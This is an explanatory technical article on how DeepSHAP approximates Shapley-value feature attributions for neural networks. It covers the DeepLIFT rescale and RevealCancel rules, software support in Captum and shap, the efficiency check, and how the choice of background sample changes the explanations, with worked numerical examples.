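# How DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values and how much its explanations vary between runs

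## What a Shapley value is and why neural networks need an approximation

DeepSHAP is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. Suppose a network takes a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results and returns a risk of death. DeepSHAP compares that risk with the average risk of some other patients and divides the difference among the inputs, to show how much each one raised or lowered the prediction. It approximates a division that Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953. Computing that division exactly takes so many evaluations of the network that practitioners mostly use estimates, which DeepSHAP produces quickly.

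Methods of this kind are called feature attribution methods. A feature is one input variable, and an attribution is the share of a prediction, possibly negative, credited to one feature. The explained input is the one whose prediction the attributions account for, here a single patient. Part of the demand for such explanations is legal. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point to the "right to explanation" in Europe's data protection regulation and to the notices that US lenders must give applicants they reject.

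In a linear model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's contribution is easy to calculate. Feature $i$ contributes its weight times its value, $\beta_i x_i$, when the input is compared with one whose features are all zero. It is better to compare the feature with its average, $\mu_i$, which gives a contribution of $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. A neural network has no single weight that gives a feature's contribution, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

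### The average over all orders

Shapley asked how to divide something that a group produces jointly among its members. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. When a group $S$, called a coalition, comes to work, the profit is $v(S)$. The change in profit when another employee joins $S$ is that employee's marginal contribution, which depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is to average each employee's marginal contribution over every possible order of arrival.

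*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced DeepSHAP, gives a small example. Three men take a quiz and together win $1 for each question the highest scorer gets right. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5. If the first man arrives before the second, he adds $5. If he arrives after, he adds only $1, because he raises the best score from 4 to 5. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders of arrival, so his Shapley value is the average, $3. The second man adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing otherwise, so his value is $2. The third man never adds anything, so his value is $0.

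With $F$ the set of all $N$ players, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of player $i$ to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of the $N!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(N-|S|-1)!$ ways.

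Why average over orders, and not share things out some other way? The usual defence is a list of four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full group earns, less whatever the empty group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each, and doubling every payoff doubles every share.

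Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four properties: efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It starts with a game that has value 1 if every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team are null players, so they get nothing. The team members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to 1. Every other game is a weighted sum of such team games, so linearity determines its shares too.

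### What it means for a feature to be absent

To apply this to a prediction, we treat the features as players and let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in $S$ are available. But a network can't compute an output with features missing. Its first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results, so every input must have a value.

Setting a feature to zero is not the same as removing it. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that includes a person's gender as a 0 or a 1. With one coding, gender gets an attribution of 0 for a male subject. With the codes swapped, it gets −10, although the two models make identical predictions. Another option is to train a separate model for every subset of features, as an older technique for linear regression does. For a neural network, this would take an impractical amount of computation, and the result would describe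 all of those models rather than the one in use.

The usual practice is therefore to fill in the absent features with values from a baseline, which is a single comparison input. Evaluating a coalition means running the network on a hybrid input that takes the present features from the explained input and the rest from the baseline. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), a paper on the equivalent calculation for decision trees, gives an example of the kind of question this answers, which is why a model assigns person A a higher risk of stroke than person B.

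The attributions depend heavily on the choice of person B. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the explained input. Against the baseline (0, 0), changing only one feature leaves the output at 0, so the two features share the credit equally and each gets an attribution of ½. Against (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct for the baseline used.

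Since no single baseline is neutral, practitioners generally use many. The background sample is the set of baselines over which the method averages, usually a random draw from the training data, and the background size $m$ is the number of baselines in it. The payoff of a coalition becomes

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the network, $x_S$ holds the explained input's values for the present features, and $b^{(j)}_{\bar S}$ holds the $j$-th baseline's values for the absent ones. The Shapley value of this game is the interventional Shapley value; some authors call it "marginal". The name reflects the way the calculation sets features by hand, with absent features taking background values regardless of the features that are present. Efficiency now has a concrete meaning: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction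 on the background. If the network puts a patient's risk at 30% and the background average is 10%, the attributions sum to 20 percentage points.

The conditional Shapley value instead fills in absent features with values that are plausible given the present ones. For example, a tall patient's missing weight is drawn from the weights of other tall people. This requires a model of how the features depend on one another, and it can give a nonzero value to a feature that the network never uses but that correlates with one it does use.

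Researchers still argue over which version is right. The interventional version produces hybrid inputs that could not exist, such as the male housewife in Covert and Lee's lecture slides, *Shapley values* (2022). Training has not fixed how a model behaves on such inputs, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls an "out-of-distribution" problem. In favor of the interventional version, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports a test on a model of loan default. The researchers replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, in the order that each version ranked them, and the interventional order lowered the predicted risk much further. This is good evidence about what drives the model's output, but it does not settle which version better describes the applicants, because the test only measures how well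 each version finds features that the model uses.

In practice, explanations of neural networks mostly use interventional Shapley values, because conditional ones are so hard to estimate. Lundberg and Lee defined their attributions with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features in order to compute them. The two versions are equal under that assumption, but with real, correlated data the computation gives the interventional version.

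### The cost of an exact answer

A set of $N$ features has $2^N$ coalitions, and each must be evaluated on every baseline. With $m$ baselines, explaining one input therefore takes $m\cdot 2^N$ runs of the network. For 21 features, a modest number for medical data, there are 2,097,152 coalitions. With 100 baselines, a background size that *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes as common in tutorials, the total is about 210 million runs. Each additional feature doubles the total, so 30 features would need over 100 billion runs.

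*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard enumeration program on small networks with 100 background samples. The program took seconds for problems of up to $2^{20}$ coalitions, or 20 features, but ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card for anything larger. Smaller batches would presumably raise that limit only a little, because each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The paper's own algorithm avoids full enumeration by proving upper and lower bounds for whole groups of coalitions at once. It found exact values for problems of up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, with a median time of 316 seconds at that size, and gave useful bounds on one dataset with 60 features. It failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

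An efficient algorithm for computing exact Shapley values is unlikely to exist for neural networks in general. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them for every network with sigmoid units, even with a single baseline. Their proof starts from weighted voting, where it is hard to decide whether a given voter can ever change the outcome. They convert any such vote into a network in which one feature's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold exactly when that voter can change the outcome. An efficient way to compute Shapley values would therefore also solve the voting problem efficiently.

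Some models avoid this problem. Linear models have the closed formula given earlier, and for tree ensembles an algorithm computes interventional values exactly in time proportional to the size of the model and the number of baselines. For networks, one can estimate the values by sampling orders at random and averaging over them. These estimates are correct on average, but their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

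### DeepSHAP as a shortcut

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper presented a family of estimation methods called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). DeepSHAP, the method for deep networks, builds on DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje published the same year, after a 2016 preprint. DeepLIFT compares the explained input with one reference input and passes the difference in output backward through the layers using local rules. One of these, the rescale rule, treats each nonlinear unit as linear between the two inputs. The attributions add up to the change in output, as Shapley values do. Lundberg and Lee noticed this and proposed computing Shapley values for the small components of a network, where they are easy to find, and chaining them together into attributions for the whole network.

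Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), two of whom wrote the original paper, concede in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* that the method was "briefly and informally introduced". They read the 2017 version as using a single baseline, the average of the background sample. They argue for running the backward pass once for each baseline and averaging the results, which matches the definition of the interventional Shapley value. Researchers now commonly use the name DeepSHAP for this averaged form. The computation required grows with the size of the network and the number of baselines, not the number of coalitions. For 21 features and 100 baselines, it takes about a hundred backward passes instead of 210 million evaluations.

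The approximation error is the difference between DeepSHAP's result and the exact Shapley value on the same background. It comes from DeepSHAP's local rules, so adding baselines does not remove it.

DeepSHAP's attributions can also change when the background is redrawn, which is sampling variation. A survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues lists DeepSHAP as "variance-free", which is correct for a fixed set of baselines because the same input and background always give the same attributions. But the background is usually a random draw. In a pilot experiment, *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that with small random backgrounds, both the attributions for individual inputs and the overall ranking of features shifted from one draw to the next.

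## How DeepSHAP passes credit backward through a network

DeepSHAP runs a backward pass called DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) once for each baseline, and its approximation error arises within these passes. Each pass gives every feature an attribution relative to that one baseline. The preprint *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) introduced DeepLIFT. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) described it more fully and added a second rule for nonlinear units.

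### One baseline, step by step

Take a network with two features and a single unit:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1).$$

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit first forms a weighted sum of the features, with weights 2 and 1 and a constant, or bias, of −1. The explained input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). DeepLIFT runs the network forward on both and stores every value along the way:

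| | Baseline | Explained input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Output | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The attributions must divide the output's change of 2 between the two features. The backward pass starts at the output with a multiplier of 1. The ReLU's output changed by 2 and its input by 3, so the multiplier becomes 2/3. At the weighted sum, each feature gets this multiplier times its own weight, giving 4/3 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$. The last step multiplies each result by the feature's change from the baseline. Both features changed by 1, so the attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2.

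Using the ordinary gradient would give a different answer. The slope of the ReLU at (1, 1) is 1, so multiplying the gradient by each feature's change gives 2 and 1, which add up to more than the change in the output. The total is too high because the output stayed at 0 while the weighted sum rose from −1 to 0, and the slope at the explained input doesn't reflect that. DeepLIFT's 2/3 is the average slope over the whole change in the weighted sum.

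### Multipliers and the rescale rule

A multiplier is the change in an output credited to an input, divided by the change in that input. Shrikumar and colleagues compare it to a partial derivative taken over a finite distance instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also combine in the way derivatives do. If features $x_i$ feed units $y_j$, which in turn feed an output $z$, the chain rule for multipliers is

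$$m_{x_i z}=\sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\,m_{y_j z}.$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one route from the feature to the output. As with gradients, DeepSHAP works backward from the output and reuses the later layers' calculations for every feature, so one backward pass gives the multipliers of all features.

The chain rule needs a multiplier for each single step. For a weighted sum, it is the weight. For a nonlinear unit $y=g(u)$ with one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, DeepLIFT uses the rescale rule:

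$$m_{uy}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u}=\frac{g(u)-g(u^0)}{u-u^0},$$

where $u^0$ is the unit's input when the network runs on the baseline.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the rescale rule to fix two faults of gradients. The first is that gradients can be zero for features that matter when the output is saturated. In the network $y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, the output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), but either feature alone is enough to bring it to 1. The gradient at (1, 1) is therefore zero for both features, so a gradient method gives them no credit. Between the two points, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the rescale rule sets its multiplier to ½ and gives each feature an attribution of ½. The second fault is that attributions based on gradients can jump at a threshold. For a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, the gradient times the input is 0 at $x=9.99$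 and 10.01 at $x=10.01$. With a baseline of 0, the rescale rule gives 0.01 at the second point, which is the unit's actual output.

Lundberg and Lee interpreted the same multipliers as Shapley values for the network's small components, with each input's Shapley value divided by the change in that input. If a unit has only one input, that input gets credit for the whole change in output, which is the rescale rule. For a weighted sum, each input's Shapley value is its weight times its change. Both rules therefore give exact Shapley values for the individual components they apply to.

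The chain rule makes DeepSHAP an approximation because it applies one multiplier to every coalition. In the example network, the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3 when both features change. If only $x_1$ changes, the weighted sum goes from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the two changes is 1/2. If only $x_2$ changes, the output stays at 0, so the ratio is 0. The Shapley values account for all of these cases and are 3/2 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, while the chain rule gives 4/3 and 2/3.

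### When the denominator is zero

The rescale rule divides by $\Delta u$, so it fails when a unit's input is the same for the explained input and the baseline, which makes $\Delta u$ 0. Shrikumar and colleagues then use the gradient, since the ratio approaches it as the change shrinks. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, does this for changes smaller than $10^{-10}$. Chen and colleagues instead set the ratio to 0 in their paper on propagating Shapley values through a series of models.

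The choice matters because the features feeding an unchanged unit may have changed in ways that cancel out. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+5)$, and both features rise from 0 to 3. The weighted sum is 5 in both runs. If the multiplier arriving from above is 1, the gradient convention credits $x_1$ with 3 and $x_2$ with −3, while the zero convention credits both with 0. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 0. The gradient convention gives the better answer, because the weighted sum stays positive for every mixture of old and new feature values. The unit therefore behaves as a linear function, in which the change in $x_1$ adds 3 and the change in $x_2$ subtracts 3.

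### Why the attributions add up

Efficiency requires the single-baseline attributions to add up to $\Delta f$, the prediction minus the network's output on the baseline. DeepLIFT guarantees that the multipliers times the changes add up to $\Delta f$ at every layer, not only at the input.

At the output the statement is trivial, since the multiplier is 1 and the change is $\Delta f$. Now suppose that it holds for a layer of nonlinear units with multipliers $m_j$ and changes $\Delta y_j$. One step further back, at the inputs $u_j$ of those units, the rescale rule gives

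$$\sum_j m_j\frac{\Delta y_j}{\Delta u_j}\,\Delta u_j=\sum_j m_j\,\Delta y_j,$$

so the total stays the same. Each $u_j$ is a weighted sum $b_j+\sum_i w_{ji}x_i$. The bias $b_j$ is the same in both runs and cancels, which leaves $\Delta u_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\Delta x_i$. Writing $m'_j$ for the multiplier of $u_j$, the total at the layer below is

$$\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_j m'_j w_{ji}\Bigr)\Delta x_i=\sum_j m'_j\sum_i w_{ji}\,\Delta x_i=\sum_j m'_j\,\Delta u_j.$$

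The total credit again stays the same, and repeating the two steps passes it back to the input features. Averaging the attributions over baselines preserves efficiency, so they sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the background.

Chen and colleagues prove the result for any chain of models, including chains that mix neural networks with decision trees. The proof requires only that the attributions within each model add up to the change in that model's output. The attributions don't have to be Shapley values, so any rule that divides each unit's change completely among its inputs works, even an arbitrary one.

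### The RevealCancel rule

The rescale rule gives all the inputs of a unit the same multiplier, whether they push the unit up or down. Shrikumar and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose the input being explained is (5, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 3. The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The feature $x_1$ then gets 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, which sum to 0, while $x_2$ gets all 3. This is misleading, because the minimum would have stayed at 0 if either feature had stayed at 0.

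Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part $\Delta u^+$, the sum of all the weighted changes that push it up, and a negative part $\Delta u^-$. It then treats the two parts as players in a two-player game. The positive part's share of the output is its average effect over the two orders of arrival:

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\bigl[g(u^0+\Delta u^+)-g(u^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(u^0+\Delta u^-+\Delta u^+)-g(u^0+\Delta u^-)\bigr].$$

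The formula for $\Delta y^-$ is the same, with $\Delta u^+$ and $\Delta u^-$ swapped. Inputs that raise $u$ get the multiplier $\Delta y^+/\Delta u^+$, and inputs that lower it get $\Delta y^-/\Delta u^-$.

In the example, $\Delta u^+$ is 5 and $\Delta u^-$ is −3. The positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5 if it arrives first and from 0 to 2 if it arrives second, so its share is the average, 3.5. The negative part does nothing if it arrives first and lowers the output from 5 to 2 if it arrives second, so its share is −1.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so $x_1$ gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and $x_2$ gets 1.5. These are also the exact Shapley values.

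RevealCancel only helps when some inputs raise a unit's value and others lower it. In the first example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$, both features raise it, so they form one group and still get 4/3 and 2/3. Chen and colleagues describe the two rules as members of one family. Each rule sorts a unit's inputs into groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their weighted changes. The rescale rule uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would make the result more accurate, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

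Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They used attributions to choose up to 20% of an image's pixels to erase, trying to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. RevealCancel picked the most effective pixels of all the methods they compared, and replacing it with the rescale rule in some layers made the results worse.

On simulated DNA sequences, the results were more mixed. The network had to recognize sequences that contain the binding patterns of two proteins together. When every layer used the rescale rule, the attributions sometimes missed one of the patterns. When every layer used RevealCancel, the attributions included both patterns but were noisier. The cleanest results came from using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and the rescale rule in the convolutional layers. The researchers think that the inputs to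 a unit that does not fire may be noise. The rescale rule gives these inputs no credit, while RevealCancel may give them some. Both tests measure how well attributions identify the inputs a network relies on, not how close they come to exact Shapley values.

### Max, softmax and products

Some operations in a network have several inputs and are not weighted sums, so neither the linear rule nor the rescale rule covers them. A common example is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to handle such operations. Lundberg and Lee answered with an algorithm that sorts the inputs and finds the exact Shapley values of a maximum in about $M^2$ steps for $M$ inputs, compared with about $M\cdot 2^M$ for direct enumeration. The algorithm gives the three quiz players, who scored 5, 4 and 0, the correct shares of $3, $2 and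 $0.

The software uses a cruder rule for max pooling. Both Captum and SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, an older version of the shap package's code for TensorFlow, compare the maximum in the explained input with the maximum in the baseline. The position that holds the larger of the two gets credit for the whole change. For the quiz scores, with a baseline of zeros, this rule gives the first man all $5.

For an operation on two inputs that both vary, such as a product, the two packages average over the two possible orders. This gives the exact Shapley values of the operation taken by itself. When a product changes from $a_0b_0$ to $ab$, the share of the first factor is

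$$\tfrac12\bigl[(ab-a_0b)+(ab_0-a_0b_0)\bigr]=(a-a_0)\,\frac{b+b_0}{2},$$

so its multiplier is the average of the other factor's two values. Captum uses the same average for products of matrices, which are central to the attention layers of language models.

Captum also applies the two-order rule when a network takes the larger or smaller of two values. An elementwise maximum of the scores 5 and 4 therefore splits the $5 into $3 and $2, while a max-pooling layer over the same scores splits it into $5 and $0. The minimum of 5 and 3 is split evenly if the network uses the built-in operation, but into 0 and 3 if it uses the ReLU construction above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in general terms, saying that their method does not guarantee implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions.

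Softmax, usually the last layer of a classifier, turns class scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The older shap code breaks softmax into these steps and applies a rule to each. Captum does the same when a network calls softmax as a function. But if the network contains softmax as a layer object, Captum divides each probability's change by the change in the same class's score, so the explained class's own score gets the whole change in probability. A feature that makes class A more likely only by lowering the score of class B then gets no credit.

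Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by explaining the scores that enter the last layer instead of the probabilities. Their example is a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax, applied to $x_1+x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0). For an input of (50, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0.5. For (100, 100), the probability is again almost 1, and the two features get 0.25 each. The attribution of $x_1$ has halved although its value has doubled, because the probability can't exceed 1 and both features now share the same increase. With several classes, the researchers also subtract each feature's average attribution over all classes, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities and only the differences between classes matter.

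### What the software supports

The two main programs that run DeepSHAP are DeepExplainer, in the shap package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, and DeepLiftShap, in Captum. According to SHAP's current documentation, DeepExplainer accepts TensorFlow and PyTorch models and explains each output of a network separately. For PyTorch models, it can also attribute outputs to the inputs of a chosen layer instead of the original features. DeepLiftShap requires at least two baselines, and Captum's plain DeepLift class is meant for users with only one.

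Neither program offers RevealCancel. The rule is missing from the older shap code, according to a comment there, and is planned for "later releases" of Captum, according to the library's guide, *attribution algorithms*. The original DeepLIFT code includes it, but the project's README, in a copy on ecosyste.ms, lists tests only with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, which date from 2018 and 2019. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), a paper on an R package, presents both RevealCancel and the rescale rule. A published "DeepSHAP" result therefore nearly always uses the rescale rule.

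Both programs use the deep learning framework's automatic differentiation. They run the explained inputs and the baselines together as one batch, then compute a gradient, replacing the derivative of each supported nonlinear operation with its multiplier. An operation without a rule keeps its ordinary derivative, which is correct only if the operation is linear. If Captum had no rule for the ReLU in the first example, it would return 2 and 1, the same result as the gradient, without any error message.

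The way a programmer writes an operation can determine whether it has a rule. A PyTorch network can include a ReLU as a module (a named layer object) or call it as a bare function. The developer gabrieltseng, who added PyTorch support to shap, explained that shap works along the modules, so it handles a network correctly when modules capture all of its operations. Captum long had the same limitation, but its code as of June 2026 also intercepts many bare functions, including ReLU, GELU, exponentials, squares, max pooling and matrix products.

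Captum still stops with an error if a network uses the same nonlinear module twice, because it stores only one set of values per module. It also cannot reach the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, such as the LSTM, a common layer for sequences. Users have to rebuild these layers from separate parts.

### The check that attributions add up

Correct rules guarantee efficiency, so a sum that does not match suggests that something went wrong. DeepExplainer checks the sum by default. In the older TensorFlow code, it stops with an error if the attributions miss the required total by 0.01 or more, and the message gives the cause as either rounding or an operation that the program does not fully support. Captum reports the gap, which it calls the convergence delta, only if the user asks for it.

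tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, part of the documentation of a genomics package with its own version of the method, shows how large the gap is in practice. The tutorial explains one DNA sequence against 20 shuffled versions of it. On an ordinary processor, the gaps were around one millionth or less. On a graphics card, they ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.0005, which the tutorial attributes to lower numerical precision. The tutorial then replaces the ReLU's multiplier with its ordinary derivative, and the gaps grow to between 1.8 and 12.1. An error of this kind is hard to miss. The tutorial also warns that the method fails if the user leaves dropout on, a training technique that switches off units at random. For doubtful cases, it recommends comparing the gap with the size of the prediction and repeating a few explanations on an ordinary processor.

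A fixed tolerance such as 0.01 can be too loose for networks with small outputs and too strict for those with large ones. If a network predicts a rare disease and all its probabilities are below 0.01, attributions of zero for every feature would pass the check. Rounding alone could cause a failure when outputs run into the thousands. DeepExplainer also checks the attributions only after averaging over the background, so an excess for one baseline can cancel a shortfall for another. Captum avoids this by reporting a separate gap for each pair of explained input and baseline.

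A gap of exactly zero is little evidence that the individual attributions are right, because the check tests one equation and a network with 21 features has 21 attributions. Adding 10 to one attribution and subtracting 10 from another would not change the sum. In the examples above, dividing the minimum into 0 and 3 passes the check, and so does dividing the quiz prize into $5, $0 and $0, although neither matches the exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues describe their own attributions, which satisfy efficiency at every layer, as biased estimates of the interventional Shapley values. The check can catch a missing rule or a network left in training mode, but it cannot detect the approximation error.

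## How the background sample enters the result

DeepSHAP averages its backward passes over the background sample because the interventional Shapley value of any model is an average over baselines.

### Why averaging is correct

Let $v_j(S)=f(x_S,b^{(j)}_{\bar S})$ be the payoff of coalition $S$ when the $j$-th baseline alone fills in the absent features. The payoff over the whole background is the average of these, $v(S)=\frac1m\sum_j v_j(S)$. Shapley values are linear, so the values of an averaged game are the averages of the values of the separate games:

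$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_i(v_j).$$

The general formula for the Shapley value also shows that a value computed with $m$ baselines is the average of the $m$ single-baseline Shapley values. Each marginal contribution to $v$ is an average of $m$ single-baseline contributions, and its weight depends only on the size of the coalition, so the sum over baselines can move outside the sum over coalitions. Chen and colleagues built the 2022 version of DeepSHAP on this result, and the exact algorithm for tree ensembles relies on it too.

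DeepSHAP replaces each exact value $\phi_i(v_j)$ with the result of a DeepLIFT pass:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} m^{(j)}_{x_i f}\,\bigl(x_i-b^{(j)}_i\bigr).$$

Here $m^{(j)}_{x_i f}$ is the multiplier of feature $i$ in the pass for the $j$-th baseline, and plain $m$ is the number of baselines. The averaging adds no approximation error, so on a given background, DeepSHAP's error is the average of the errors of its passes, and errors with opposite signs partly cancel.

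SHAP's older TensorFlow code applies this formula directly, multiplying each multiplier by the matching difference and taking the mean. According to a SHAP example notebook, this takes two runs of the network per baseline, or 200 runs for a background of 100. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* (Yin, Lu and Mei, 2026) uses the same formula with 200 randomly drawn training records to explain a network's predictions of which employees will leave.

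### The example network with four baselines

Take the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$ again, with the explained input (1, 1) and an output of 2. The background now has four baselines, and DeepSHAP makes one pass for each:

| Baseline | Output on baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
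| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.417 | 1.25 |

The first row is the calculation from the previous section. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ has not changed, so it gets no credit, and $x_2$ gets credit for the whole increase in output from 1 to 2. With the baseline (0, 1), the weighted sum and the output both rise from 0 to 2, and $x_1$ gets all the credit. The last baseline is identical to the explained input, so both features get zero, but it still counts as one of the four and pulls the averages toward zero.

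The averages add up to 1.25, which is the prediction of 2 minus the average prediction of 0.75, as efficiency requires. None of the four baselines gives the final pair of attributions by itself. The attribution of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 2 across the baselines, so its average depends heavily on which baselines are in the background.

### The 2017 and 2022 versions

Averaging the baselines first and making a single pass would take less computation. In the example, the average input is (0.5, 0.5), where the network's output is 0.5. Between this point and (1, 1), the weighted sum and the output both rise from 0.5 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1 and the attributions are 1 and 0.5. They add up to 1.5 instead of 1.25 because the network's output on the average input differs from its average output on the four baselines. A more accurate backward pass would not remove this difference, since the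 exact Shapley values for the single baseline (0.5, 0.5) are also 1 and 0.5.

Chen and colleagues read the original DeepSHAP as using the average of the background sample as a single baseline, and argue that this is wrong for nonlinear models. It is correct for linear models, because each baseline contributes $\beta_i(x_i-b_i^{(j)})$ and the average of these terms equals the term for the average baseline.

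The 2017 paper largely supports their reading. Lundberg and Lee assume that the features are independent and that the model is linear, so they can set the absent features to their averages and run the network once. They say DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values under both assumptions, provided that its reference input represents the average input. Their multiplier formula divides by the difference between a value and its expectation. A forerunner of the paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), recommended DeepLIFT as a "sampling-free" approximation, which also suggests a single reference.

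The equations do not specify how to compute the expectation for a hidden unit. It could be the unit's average value over the background or its value when the network runs on the average input. These two values differ in a nonlinear network, as 0.75 and 0.5 do in the example.

According to its README, the SHAP package already averaged over a set of baselines in release 0.20.2, an early version, whereas the original DeepLIFT used only one. The package may never have used a single baseline. The README's example drew 100 random training images. DeepLIFT's developers had also suggested averaging over several baselines as a heuristic. So the 2022 paper changed the written account of DeepSHAP and gave a reason for averaging, more than it changed what users were already doing.

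A user can still get the 2017 version by accident if they pass the program a single averaged row as the background. The check on the sum of attributions would not catch this mistake. In the example, the program would use 0.5 as the average prediction, and the attributions 1 and 0.5 would add up to 2 − 0.5, as the check requires.

The prediction at the average input can differ from the average prediction, and more data does not remove the gap. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) uses the model $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where the features are independent and standard normal. The model predicts 1 at the average input, (0, 0), while the average prediction is 2. This gap of 1 comes from the squared term.

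### A black image and a thousand photographs

Chen and colleagues tested how the background affects explanations of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, small color photographs in ten classes, with about 76% test accuracy. They explained its predictions first against one all-black image, a common choice for DeepLIFT, and then against 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels received a large share of the total attribution with the random images but little with the black one, even in a picture where dark pixels were common and seemed important to the content. Two other attribution methods that use baselines showed the same pattern.

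With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel in the explained input an attribution of zero, because the pixel's value doesn't differ from the baseline. The exact Shapley value is also zero, because swapping one black pixel for another never changes the output.

Chen and colleagues call the black-baseline attributions biased, which is true if they are meant to compare the image with ordinary photographs. Zero is the right value for a black pixel when the comparison is with a black image, but few people would want to know why a network classifies a photograph differently from a black image. The claim that the second set of attributions is more sensible rests mainly on looking at the images, but it is still a good reason to avoid a black baseline whenever darkness itself could matter, for example when a dark shape identifies an animal.

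### Older men compared with everyone, or with each other

Changing the background can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a network on NHANES I, a US health survey, to predict whether a person would die within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man using two backgrounds. Age and gender had large attributions when the background was drawn from all participants, because many of them were younger or female. When the background was older men, gender had no effect, age had less, and physical activity became much more important.

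Gender gets an attribution of zero for the same reason as the black pixels, since every baseline has the same value as the explained input. The increase for physical activity is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that exercise may do more to extend active life in older people. If the network has learned this pattern, the effect of activity will look larger when the hybrid inputs all describe older men. But the attribution would also change if older men have different activity levels from the general population, even if the network gives activity the same effect at every age.

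The background sample also changes the total of the attributions. Suppose a man's predicted risk is 60%, and the average prediction is 20% for all participants and 50% for older men. His attributions add up to 40 percentage points when the background is all participants and 10 when it is older men. Comparing the size of an attribution across the two explanations is therefore misleading unless the reader also knows both averages.

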